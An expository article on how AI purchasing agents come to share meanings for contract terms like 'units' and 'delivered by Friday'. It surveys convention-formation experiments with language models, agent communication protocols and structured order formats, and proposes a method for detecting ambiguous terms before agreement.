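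An agent can use what it learns about one supplier to predict what others in the same trade mean. Suppose a buyer's agent enters a trade where either 80% or 20% of suppliers use "unit" for a pack, and it considers the two equally likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one deal is enough to show what a supplier means. If supplier A means packs, the probability that the 80% figure is correct rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that the next supplier means packs is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

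| What the agent has learned | Chance that A means packs | Chance that B means packs | Chance that a new supplier means packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A means packs | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| A and B both mean packs | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| A means packs, B means single items | 100% | 0% | 50% |

An agent that kept one meaning for everybody would misread B in the last row, and an agent that learned about each supplier separately could not use what it learned from A when it met B. The agent would learn nothing new about B from ten more orders from A, because they all come from the same supplier. However many suppliers turn out to mean packs, the probability that a new one does never rises above 80%, because one supplier in five is an exception even in a pack-counting trade, so it is still worth asking a new partner.

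The account also explains why people's descriptions get shorter. A speaker who isn't sure how a partner will interpret one word can add others, then drop them once the short version has worked.

### Two copies of GPT-5 learn to match tangrams

The clearest evidence that language models can build a shared usage comes from *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). The study paired two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. Each pair saw the same 10 tangrams and played 50 turns, in five blocks that each used every tangram once. On each turn, the director wrote one description, the matcher picked a tangram without replying, and both then saw whether the choice was right. They swapped roles after every turn.

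| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | Between the other two | About 30 |

Two copies of one model have exactly the same training, yet they often misunderstood each other's descriptions of an unfamiliar figure at first, when their accuracy was 56%. Accuracy reached 86% in the second block, so they must have learned most of what they needed from a single round of feedback. By the end, they also reused about twice as large a share of their earlier words as human pairs did.

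The copies didn't shorten their descriptions, though. Jones and colleagues point out that a model has no built-in reason to be brief and can look up its exact earlier wording. This hardly matters in commerce. Two agents that write "2,000 single items at the buyer's warehouse by 5 p.m. on Friday" in every order use a few more words than they need, but a newcomer can still understand their orders.

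The mixed pairs improved slowly. People usually compared a figure to something, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. Such comparisons made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs and 5% of those between copies of GPT-5. Directors also reused more of the last description if it had succeeded than if it had failed, except when GPT-5 described figures to a person, where there was no clear difference.

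In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its exchanges with people were then about as brief as those between two people, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. But the mixed pairs were still clearly less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. When two copies of GPT-5 with the new instructions played each other, they became brief and accurate, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had refined the instructions on games between copies.

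Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is a property of the pair, because partners need to interpret things similarly before they can build on each other's descriptions. If that is right, two firms can't assume that their agents will develop a shared usage just because each agent does so with a copy of itself. It is unclear whether unrelated models would behave like the copies or like the mixed pairs, because every AI pair in this experiment used the same model.

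### When repetition made agents worse

In the basket task, human pairs improved from 80% to over 90% accuracy across four rounds, while paired copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92.2% to 90.1%, then 84.4% and finally 76.6%. The copies used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and didn't use fewer in later rounds.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

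| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, with a few extra ones for the matcher |
| Task on each round | Pick one figure | Put all the baskets in order |
| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Talk | One description, no reply | Free chat |
| Feedback | After every choice | Between rounds |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning effort | GPT-5.2, reasoning turned off |

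The basket task involves much more bookkeeping, because the director has to remember which basket is next and the matcher has to keep track of which ones it has placed. In later rounds, the AI director sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. Neither mistake is a disagreement about meaning. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on, the steep decline disappeared. With low or medium reasoning effort, the copies scored 11 or 12 baskets out of 12 (91.7% or 100%) in every round.

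Zeng and colleagues still see no sign of common ground in these runs, because accuracy didn't steadily improve. But a pair that begins with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve, so accuracy can't show whether common ground formed, and there were at most two runs per setting. Lapses of attention probably explain much of the original decline, but not all of it. Sometimes the director repeated a description that had worked in an earlier round, and the matcher chose a different basket.

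The AI matchers also confirmed constantly, often by repeating the whole description and asking whether they had the right basket. In some exchanges the director answered properly but the matcher still placed the wrong basket, so the two had agreed on a description but not on which picture it described.

Zeng and colleagues also tried a few games between different models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% accuracy whichever of them directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8.3% with one directing and 62.5% with the roles reversed. These mixed pairs did worse than pairs of copies of the same model. But each arrangement was played only once or twice, and the models are now about a year old, so the results are only a reason to test two unlike agents before relying on them to learn from each other.

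### Training models to build on earlier exchanges

Researchers have also tried to train models to follow the human pattern. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took their examples from 2,000 television scripts, where characters often mention something at length and later refer to it briefly. They trained two small models to prefer the brief form for later mentions. They also trained them to prefer the full form for first mentions, because the models might otherwise have used shorthand before the listener could know what it meant. A special marker helped the models distinguish the two cases.

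Hua and colleagues tested the models in a word-guessing game like Taboo, in which the speaker must describe an everyday item without naming it. After training, Google's Gemma shortened its descriptions by 26% over six repetitions and Meta's Llama by 14%, while the listening model became more accurate. Untrained models often wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. The researchers found that prompting alone didn't work well, although GPT-5's success with the humanlike instructions suggests it may work better with newer models.

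In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model without using human conversations as examples. They had one model describe pictures to another, sampled four descriptions for each target, and recorded which ones led the listener to the right picture. The training then favoured the shortest successful description over all longer ones and all that had failed. With human listeners and ordinary photographs, the trained model shortened its descriptions by 41% over the course of a game, while success rose by about 15%. Descriptions became 7% longer when the researchers rewarded only success, and the listener's accuracy dropped almost to chance when they rewarded only brevity.

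The same reward could be dangerous in a supply contract. In the picture game, the speaker finds out after every turn whether the listener chose correctly. A supplier whose goods always arrive before Friday gets no such feedback on how the buyer reads "delivered by Friday". Hua and colleagues found that people and trained models most often shorten a description by dropping a phrase. If two agents drop "at the buyer's warehouse" because nothing has gone wrong, they lose the words that had kept them reading the term the same way. An agent should shorten a term only after the two sides have encountered or discussed a case in which the dropped words would have made a difference.

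### From pairs to whole populations

An agent that handles procurement for a firm may deal with hundreds of suppliers, each of which deals with many other buyers. The naming game is a simple model of how a shared name can spread through such a population without anyone choosing it for the group. In the classical version, each player starts with an empty list of names for an object. Two randomly chosen players meet, and one says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other player already has that name, both delete every other name from their lists. If not, the other player adds it. The number of names grows at first, then shrinks until everyone uses the same one.

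Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the game for groups of 24 language-model agents. In each meeting, two agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. Three of the four models tested settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement in about the same number of rounds.

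Individual agents' behavior explains the outcome. In tests of Llama 3.1 with only two letters to choose from, an agent that had just matched its partner chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. A letter therefore spreads as agents match on it, and once everyone uses it, no agent has a reason to change.

Some letters were more likely than others to become the group's shared choice, even when single agents showed no preference between them. Given Q and M, an agent with no memory chose each about half the time. An agent that had picked M when its partner picked Q, and then Q when its partner picked M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The preference for M appeared only when agents had a history to interpret, and over many meetings it pushed the whole group towards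 M.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, followed this up with four models and eleven pairs of words. To study very large groups, they used simulated agents that chose words with probabilities taken from the real models. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. The winning word was more predictable in larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

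The winning word also depended on which model the agents ran on. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had started with almost the same tendencies. Two groups of firms using different models could settle on different meanings for a term, and each group would have a long record of using its own meaning successfully.

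### Who meets whom, and how fast names spread

In real markets, agents don't meet at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 of these simulated agents in networks of different shapes. When each agent had only four possible partners, agreement took up to twelve times as long as when anyone could meet anyone. But the shape of the network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most games in every network. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4o agents preferred "she" when everyone could meet but mostly chose "he" when each had four partners.

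Agents with many partners have a lot of influence over whether an established name lasts. In the network with the most uneven connections, Passaro and colleagues could overturn a name by having the best-connected 3% of agents always use the alternative. It typically took 16% when they chose the agents at random and 35% when they chose the least-connected ones. A marketplace or large buyer that uses "delivered" differently might change what the word means for everyone else, even unintentionally.

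Language models also agree suspiciously fast. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve small models that anyone can download, and ten formed conventions. The classical naming game took a median of 2,076 meetings to reach agreement, but six of the models needed only 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. Records survive for five of those six, and they show that the agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list.

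All the agents had seen the ten names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf ran the game again with a separately shuffled list for each agent. Agents using those five models still settled on a common name, this time in 75 to 129 meetings, so they evidently favoured certain names as well as certain positions in the list. All the models that reached agreement with shuffled lists did so between 2 and 28 times faster than the classical game. Much of the apparent negotiation was therefore a preference that the agents had shared from the start.

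This supports the idea that common training can partly replace a history of dealing, but only between agents with the same training. Every population in these studies was made up of copies of a single model. Some critics also suspect that models reproduce naming experiments they have read about. For both reasons, the speed at which copies agree on a letter is very weak evidence of how quickly a firm's agent would reach a shared meaning with a stranger's agent.

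### Whether a settled name is like a trade usage

A name that every agent in a group uses looks much like a trade usage. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, offer three tests for deciding whether a regularity in a group's behaviour is a norm:

- Behaviour in the group becomes more uniform.
- The members keep it that way, or once did, by affecting something the others act as if they care about.
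- Similar groups can end up with different regularities.

Sharecropping in India, where landowners and labourers divide the harvest, illustrates the last test. A survey of over 300 villages found that almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but that the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. A newcomer therefore could not work out the local shares by studying the land.

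By these tests, the letters in the first naming-game study are norms, but weak ones, because some letters won much more often than others. Anagnou and Salge argue that the winning word in the very large groups that Flint and colleagues simulated isn't a norm, because repeated runs can't produce a different one. The distinction affects how easily a newcomer can predict the usage. If a built-in preference always decides the winner, a newcomer running on the same model may be able to find the word by simulating the game with copies of itself, but it has to learn the word from the group when the outcome depends on chance.

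Learning a usage by making mistakes does less harm in the games than it would in real trade. A newcomer to a group that has settled on one of ten letters will probably pick the wrong one, lose 50 points, see what its partner picked and switch. In a real trade, a newcomer may learn that "units" means packs only when 20,000 items arrive. Newcomers to human trades can also consult price lists, standard terms and colleagues. A private usage among agents starts to work like a trade usage only when a newcomer can look it up or ask about it before making an agreement.

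The rewards in the games are also much simpler than those in commerce. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a procurement agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, and neither aim has points attached. A supplier may benefit from a loose use of "delivered", whereas no player in the games benefits from the letter Q itself. Agents in a real trade may therefore take longer to settle on a shared usage, or may settle on the one that suits the stronger side.

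### What to remember about a partner

The hierarchical account suggests that an agent should keep a record for each partner and another for the trade. What it has learned about a partner should override its assumptions about the trade, and the trade record should count partners instead of orders. The two-level calculation treats a supplier's meaning as known after one deal, but a real record should also show how well the evidence supports that meaning. The buyer's agent might keep the following notes about the supplier in the running example.

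| Term | Agreed meaning | Evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 units | 2,000 single items, sent as 200 packs of ten | Both agents confirmed it in writing, and the warehouse counted the items | Orders that don't divide into full packs |
| Delivered by Friday | Not discussed | Twelve orders arrived on Thursday without complaint | An order that leaves on Friday and arrives on Monday |
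| Returns within 30 days | 30 days from arrival at the buyer's warehouse | Both agents confirmed it in writing | Any actual return |

The last column keeps an agent from treating a lack of complaints as agreement. The notes should also include the date, the model and mandate in use at the time, and the type of order they cover, since a supplier may count differently for wholesale and retail customers. Vaduguru and colleagues could give their models the complete history of a short game, but they warn that the history of a more complex relationship may be too long for a model to process at once. A short record of meanings is therefore more useful than old transcripts.

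Keeping such a record on only one side can cause a misunderstanding. Suppose the two agents have started writing "the usual terms", and the supplier then clears its agent's memory. The buyer's agent still knows what the phrase means, but the supplier's agent will fill in its own defaults and may not notice that anything is missing. If both agents had forgotten, they would probably spell out the terms again. In the negotiation game of Yao and colleagues, wiping one partner's memory between rounds also hurt two of the three models. Both firms should keep the same record outside their agents, and the agents should compare copies before they use any shorthand.

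A model update is harder to notice because the record survives. There seems to be no study of how an update affects a convention between two agents, but in the naming games, models that made nearly the same choices without any history reacted differently once they had one. A firm could therefore ask its old and new models what "unit" means, get identical answers, and still find that they interpret the same record of past orders differently. A new model has less to interpret when the record spells out meanings in items, places and hours than when it uses phrases like "as before". After an update, the agents should also repeat their tests of important terms, this time with the record loaded.

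### How a bad habit gets established

Agents settle on a name quickly because they repeat whatever worked last time, but this also makes them keep a poor name. In most of the groups that Flint Ashery and colleagues studied, a name remained in use indefinitely unless enough stubborn agents insisted on another. The share of stubborn agents needed to replace a name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

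For two trading partners, the greater danger is a habit that only appears to work. Suppose again that only 3% of a supplier's orders leave by Friday but arrive later. If orders are independent, about 54% of such partners (0.97²⁰) would complete 20 orders without seeing such a case, and neither agent would have much reason to question how they use the word. If the firms then trade in larger volumes, the first late order may also be their most expensive.

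Unlike the players in a naming game, trading agents can discuss how they use a word. A player that changes its letter alone loses points, but a buyer's agent can propose that "delivered" will mean received at the warehouse from the next order onwards, and wait for the supplier's agent to accept before using it that way. The best time to do this is after the first few orders, while little money depends on the word and neither firm has built its stock system, prices or staff instructions around the current meaning.

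## What message formats and shared vocabularies fix, and what they leave open

The buyer's agent and the supplier's agent could skip much of this talk if they used a message format with predefined terms. A newcomer could then look up "delivered" instead of learning what it means only after an order arrives late. Computer scientists have been designing such formats for agents since the early 1990s.

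### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

The two best-known early standards were KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and FIPA-ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both label each message with a speech act, the action the sender performs by sending it, such as asking, informing or proposing. Another field names the vocabulary, or ontology, that defines the words in the message. A buyer's agent might send a "request" with the content "deliver 2,000 units" and the name of a vocabulary for its trade.

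As Zhou and colleagues note, these languages gave every type of message preconditions and expected effects. In FIPA-ACL, these concern what the agents believe and intend. An agent may inform another of a fact only if it believes the fact itself and doesn't think the other already has a view on it. The expected effect is that the other comes to believe it too. FIPA-ACL also has a "not-understood" message for reporting that a message made no sense, but an agent can use it only if it has noticed the problem.

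Critics objected that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. Suppose a supplier's agent informs the buyer that the goods have left when they haven't. The agent broke the standard if it was lying, but not if it was mistaken, and the buyer can't tell which without inspecting the supplier's software. If the agent runs on a language model, even inspecting the software might not show whether it lied.

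In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued for defining messages by the public commitments they create. An offer then commits the supplier to delivering 2,000 units if the buyer pays, whatever its agent was thinking. Anyone with the messages and the delivery records can check whether the supplier kept that commitment. Burgess (2026) takes a similar view in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*. In his Promise Theory, agents can't see inside each other and can only work with the promises each makes about its own behaviour. If an offer *b*₁ and an acceptance *b*₂ don't match exactly, only their overlap, *b*₁ ∩ *b*₂, passes between the agents. When a supplier offers goods dispatched by Friday and a buyer accepts goods received by Friday, the overlap is the goods that arrive by Friday.

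Public commitments remove the need to check what an agent believes or intends, but both sides still have to agree on what counts as "deliver". Early agent languages relied on shared vocabularies for these definitions. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, write that these handcrafted vocabularies were hard to maintain, too rigid for open-ended work and difficult to connect to web software. Language models can manage without them because they can read ordinary sentences, but this brings back the ambiguity that the vocabularies were meant to remove. A model may also mislabel its own message, for example by marking a proposal as a statement of fact.

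### The same problem in XML contracts

Sales lawyers had a similar debate about XML, a language for labelling the parts of a document so that software can process them. Its supporters hoped firms would find each other online and trade using standard labels, which each industry would define in a shared file. Gillette (2000), in *Interpretation and Standardization in Electronic Sales Contracts*, thought this would help firms make contracts but not necessarily understand what they had agreed.

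Gillette distinguishes two problems with words. When two words have one meaning, as when an Easterner asks for paper bags and a Midwesterner sells paper sacks, the firms may fail to find each other. They lose a deal but have no dispute. When one word has two meanings, the firms make a contract and discover the misunderstanding later. Gillette ran into this second problem in a Midwestern restaurant where "soda" meant only sparkling water.

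A shared definition file can deal with many such words. Gillette was more worried about trade customs, which become part of a contract without appearing in it. His main example, loosely based on a real case, is an order for 30,000 tons of phosphate. The market price collapses, and the buyer refuses to take more than 15,000 tons, saying that custom lets a buyer change an order by up to 50%. The seller replies that custom allows at most 10%. Both could be right about the customs of their own local markets. The number and the unit are clear, and no label in the file would have shown that the two customs differed.

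Gillette also pointed out that XML would make such disputes more likely because it brings together strangers from different markets. The same applies to AI agents. He was hopeful that a central body could settle some customs for everyone, as the International Chamber of Commerce had done for letters of credit, but doubted that local trade associations would give up their own definitions.

### How 18 current protocols compare

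Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols for AI agents, relying mostly on the official specifications. They divide communication into three layers. The communication layer delivers messages, the syntactic layer gives them a common structure, and the semantic layer makes sure both sides understand them the same way. For the semantic layer, they ask whether a protocol has ways to clarify an ambiguous request, keep the agents' context aligned, and verify that an action or result fits the intended meaning. They grade each protocol on each point as having explicit support, partial support, or little or no support.

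Thirteen of the 18 protocols explicitly support transporting messages, and 12 explicitly support defining their structure. Only eight explicitly support context and only three support clarification, with the number for verification falling between those two. The next table shows the semantic grades of five protocols.

| Protocol | Main use | Clarification | Context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
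| MCP (Model Context Protocol) | Connecting an agent to tools and data | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| A2A (Agent2Agent) | Passing tasks between agents | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Finding and identifying agents on the open web | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| Agora | Letting agents negotiate their own formats | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
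| PXP (Predict and Explain Protocol) | Comparing a person's judgments with a model's | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

These grades are judgments about what the designers wrote down, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether agents understood each other better with one protocol than with another. The 18 are also a mixed group. One is a theoretical model in which robots settle on a shared coordinate system, and another records a person's clicks on a website so that an agent can repeat them. We can therefore infer little about any particular purchase from the totals, but the gap between structure and meaning is large enough to take seriously.

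PXP comes closest to comparing readings directly. Each side gives a prediction and an explanation, compares them with the other side's, and labels its reply accordingly. It can ratify only if both match. Two agents could test a contract term this way, comparing their explanations as well as their verdicts.

In Agora, two agents first discuss in ordinary language what each field means, including its units, and then write the result in a protocol document. They identify the document by a hash, a short code computed from its text that changes if the text does. If they use the protocol often, each agent has its language model write a small program to handle such messages, so later messages don't need the model. If something goes wrong, the agents go back to ordinary language. Newcomers can find existing documents in a shared registry, which gives them something like a written trade usage.

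The hash proves that both agents have the same document, but they can still read it differently. If the document uses "delivered by" without defining it, the buyer's program might check the arrival date while the supplier's program checks the dispatch date. The programs would then repeat the misunderstanding in every order, with no language model in the process that might detect something odd.

### What the latest versions change

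MCP's low grade for clarification was already too harsh when the survey appeared. The protocol's June 2025 changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information. In the July 2026 release, described in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail returns the result "input_required" with its questions. The client then resends its original request with the answers. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

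A2A received the top grade for clarification, but it provides something quite similar. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks lists a state in which the agent "requires additional user input to proceed". Both protocols give an agent a standard way to ask a question, but neither makes it notice that a question is needed. Like the agents in AM-Bench, an agent may carry on without asking, because "2,000 units" is a complete and valid entry.

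These protocols handle differences between software versions much better than differences in meaning. An A2A client names its version in every request, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an old client that contacts an agent supporting only version 1.0 gets an error. Both firms can therefore find out immediately that their software doesn't match, but no error appears when their agents disagree about what "delivered" means.

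The latest MCP release removed sessions, so each request has to include the information the server needs to handle it. If the agents settled the meaning of "units" in an earlier request, a later request that depends on that meaning has to repeat it or refer to a stored record of it.

### What a signed purchase proves

Newer protocols let agents spend money. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out one of these, AP2, in which a "mandate" is a signed digital document that authorises a purchase. This is narrower than the word's other sense, the instructions a principal gives its agent. A checkout mandate proves to the seller that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them.

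If the buyer is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. Otherwise they sign a set of constraints in advance, the agent puts together a purchase, and the seller checks it against each constraint. Anyone who adds a new type of constraint must also specify an algorithm for evaluating it, and ordinary deterministic code has to do the checking. A spending limit of $5,000 therefore allows the same purchases whoever applies it. This comes very close to giving both sides the same interpretation, but it covers only the purchase as proposed, not later questions such as whether a parcel that arrives on Monday is late.

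AP2 leaves the contents of the purchase to other standards, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google, Shopify, Walmart and others developed. In UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the seller signs the checkout, including its items and prices, and the buyer's side returns a signed mandate containing the full checkout. Any later change to the seller's terms makes the signature invalid, so the firms can keep the signed version as evidence. But if the two cotton traders had signed "ex 'Peerless' from Bombay", the signatures would have proved only that they had agreed on those words, which neither of them denied.

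A UCP checkout must include the items, a currency code, the totals and links to legal pages. Return policies are optional, and if the seller leaves them out, the buyer's agent has to interpret the linked pages. UCP's examples also contain ordinary text in typed fields, such as "Arrives in 2-3 business days" for a delivery and "Defective item" for a refund.

### The running example as a structured order

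The order below records the agreement between the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent in this kind of format. The field names, price and list of return reasons are invented.

```
{
  "item_id": "LAMP-7",
  "quantity": 2000,
  "unit": "EA",
  "unit_price": 250,
  "currency": "USD",
  "delivery_date": "2027-03-05",
  "return_days": 30,
  "return_reasons": ["defective", "wrong_item"]
}
```

| Field | What it settles | What it leaves open |
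|---|---|---|
| item_id | Which catalogue entry the buyer wants | Whether that entry is one lamp or a pack of ten |
| quantity and unit | 2,000 of that entry | Whether the buyer must accept 1,950 |
| unit_price and currency | $2.50 each, if the format counts in cents | Whether the price includes delivery |
| delivery_date | 5 March, not 3 May | What has to happen by then, and where |
| return_days | 30 days | When the count starts and what stops it |
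| return_reasons | Which labels the software accepts | Whether a particular scratch is a defect |

**A unit code can remove some ambiguity.** "EA" means "each" in a list of codes that the United Nations publishes, so the agents no longer have to guess what "units" means. But "each" means one of whatever the item number refers to. If LAMP-7 is a pack of ten, a buyer who orders 2,000 has ordered 20,000 lamps. The price doesn't show which is meant, because 2,000 times $2.50 is $5,000 either way. The items in UCP's sample checkouts have a price and a quantity but no unit, so the catalogue entry has to make clear what is being counted.

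The barcode system already solves this by giving a single lamp and a pack different numbers. Unique identifiers prevent misunderstandings in which one name refers to two things. Large merchant ships now have identification numbers that stay the same when their names change, and these would have distinguished the two ships named Peerless. UCP similarly builds internet domain names into the names of its features, so two firms can't accidentally use the same name for different features. The agents that argued over project_c in Yao and colleagues' game had no such identifiers.

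A standard can also fix how to write a number. UCP gives amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so 250 means $2.50, and it has a standard format for dates. These rules are valuable because an agent that read 250 as dollars would be wrong by a factor of 100.

**A valid date can still be ambiguous.** Both firms' software will accept a date in the field "delivery_date", but the field doesn't specify whether the goods must leave or arrive by 5 March. It looks more precise than the sentence "delivered by Friday" but is arguably worse, because a careful reader might ask what the sentence means, while successful validation suggests that there is nothing left to ask. In August 2026, the software company commercetools (2026) added a standard field for the period in which a shipment should arrive, which merchants had often handled with custom fields. The new field clearly refers to arrival, but it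 holds an estimate, so a buyer who needs a deadline would have to agree on one separately.

The 30 days have the same problem. According to Shopify's *Setting up return and cancellation rules*, a merchant can start the return period when each item arrives or when the last item in the order arrives. Suppose half the lamps come on Monday 1 March and the rest on Friday 5 March. If the buyer returns a lamp from the first half on 2 April, it is two days late under the first setting and in time under the second. Under the first setting, if Shopify has no delivery date, it counts from the day the seller fulfilled the order and adds some time for transport. Google's *REST Resource* page on return policies includes the starting event in the name of the policy type, "numberOfDaysAfterDelivery", and defines a day as 24 hours from the recorded time of delivery. By that rule, if a parcel arrives at 10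 a.m., the period ends at 10 a.m. on the last day, and a return that afternoon would be late.

A better order attaches an event to every date and period:

```
"arrive_by": {
  "event": "received",
  "place": "buyer's warehouse",
  "time": "2027-03-05T17:00:00Z"
},
"returns": {
  "days": 30,
  "from": "last item received",
  "until": "returned goods leave buyer"
}
```

The Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time, so the agents can't use different time zones either.

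**Some ambiguity remains whatever the format.** Both agents can use the same list of codes and still disagree about whether a lamp with a small scratch is "defective". More codes would help with common cases, such as a broken switch, but somebody would still have to judge how deep a scratch can be. The list also doesn't cover trade customs. Gillette imagines a trade in which buyers of a machine must report defects within two weeks or lose their claim. A supplier used to that rule might reject a complaint made on day 20, while the buyer points to the 30 days in the order.

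These formats also leave room for ordinary language. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for web pages, has a type called *MerchantReturnPolicy* that between 100,000 and a million web domains used in July 2026. The type includes an extra property for anything the standard ones don't cover. UCP's *Schema Reference* describes an "ask" feature for open questions that its structured operations can't answer. The buyer's agent could use it to ask about scratches before ordering.

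### When a fixed vocabulary is worth its cost

Burgess describes a trade-off between small and large languages. A small one can give each word a precise meaning, but it can't express much, and the receiver may misunderstand it unless both sides use the same version. A large one lets agents explain themselves and make up for missing words, but they may have to talk for a while before their meanings settle, which isn't guaranteed.

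A small vocabulary takes most of its work at the start, when someone has to define the terms and connect them to each firm's stock system. Someone also has to update the terms when the trade changes. Yuan and colleagues warn that a firm using several protocols also needs software to translate between them, and that a change in one protocol can force changes elsewhere. Firms may also stay with a poor standard because switching alone is useless. Gillette compares this to buying a better fax machine that can't communicate with anyone else's. Open language takes little work to set up, but the agents have to clarify and check their terms again in each new kind of deal.

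Suppose a standard costs *F* to set up, saves *s* in discussion and checking on each deal, and lowers the probability of a misunderstanding from *p*₁ to *p*₂. If a misunderstanding costs *L* on average, the standard pays for itself when the number of deals *n* is large enough:

*n* > *F* / [*s* + *L*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)]

Suppose the standard costs $1,000 to set up, saves $1 per deal and lowers the probability of a $2,000 misunderstanding from *p*₁ = 1% to *p*₂ = 0.5%. Its expected savings then exceed its setup cost from the 91st deal. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a commercial format reduces misunderstandings between agents. The calculation also assumes that the format reduces them at all, but *p*₂ may be no lower than *p*₁ if the format doesn't specify which event "delivery_date" refers to.

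Fixed vocabularies therefore suit frequent purchases of standard goods, such as lamps from a catalogue, where a few fields cover nearly everything that matters. They also give the firms fewer terms to certify. Open language suits unusual deals, such as a custom-built machine or a first order in an unfamiliar trade, where the agents don't yet know which questions matter and a form would have no place for them.

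Most orders will need both typed fields and sentences. The agents can put identities, quantities, money and dated events in the fields, and describe quality or unusual conditions in sentences. They also need a rule for conflicts between the two. If the unit field is "EA" (each) but a note reads "packed in tens as usual", the supplier's agent might treat the note as a packing instruction or as a change to the quantity. The safest rule is to stop the order until both agents have confirmed a corrected version. Always following the field would be quicker, but an agent may have filled in the field wrongly.

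## Checking a draft agreement for hidden differences in reading

Two agents can check a finished draft before either accepts it, whether they wrote it in typed fields, sentences or both. Without seeing the other's answers, each agent judges whether each event on the same list would comply with the agreement or break it. If their answers differ on an event, the draft contains a latent ambiguity. Certifying single terms measures how often two agents disagree about a word, whereas this check looks for specific disagreements so that the agents can resolve them.

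The procedure is an inference from the research below. Nobody seems to have tried it on two agents that have just negotiated a contract.

### Comparing sealed verdicts

1. Both agents load the same draft, and each also loads its own mandate and its principal's records.
2. Each side contributes events, including the delivery it actually expects. The list needs some clear successes and failures as well as doubtful cases.
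3. For every event, each agent says whether each term is kept, broken or undecided, and predicts the other agent's answer.
4. The agents exchange their answers without either seeing the other's first. Each can send a hash of its answers plus a random string, and reveal both once it has the other's hash. Without the random string, the other agent could try possible answers until one produced the same hash.
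5. They rewrite any term that split them and repeat the check on new events.

Suppose the two agents in the running example skipped the careful restatement and drafted "2,000 units, delivered by Friday, returns within 30 days".

| Event | Term | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 packs of ten arrive | units | Broken | Kept | Split |
| The goods leave on Thursday and arrive on Monday | delivered by Friday | Broken | Kept | Split |
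| A lamp from that order goes back 31 days after dispatch, which is 27 days after receipt | returns within 30 days | Kept | Broken | Split |
| The goods leave on Wednesday and arrive on Thursday | delivered by Friday | Kept | Kept | Agreement |
| The buyer returns a lamp and asks the supplier to pay the postage | returns within 30 days | Undecided | Undecided | Gap |

The agents have to judge each term separately because one difference can hide another. Suppose 2,000 single lamps leave on Thursday and arrive on Monday. The buyer's agent would say the supplier broke the agreement by delivering late. The supplier's agent would also say the supplier broke it, but by sending 1,800 packs too few. If each gave only one verdict on the whole contract, they would appear to agree.

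Repeating the check matters for the same reason. After changing the return period to "30 days from receipt", the agents might consider a lamp that leaves the buyer on day 29 and reaches the supplier on day 32. The buyer's agent calls this return on time because it stops the count when the lamp is sent, while the supplier's agent calls it late because it stops the count when the lamp arrives. Under the old wording, the supplier's agent would have called it late anyway.

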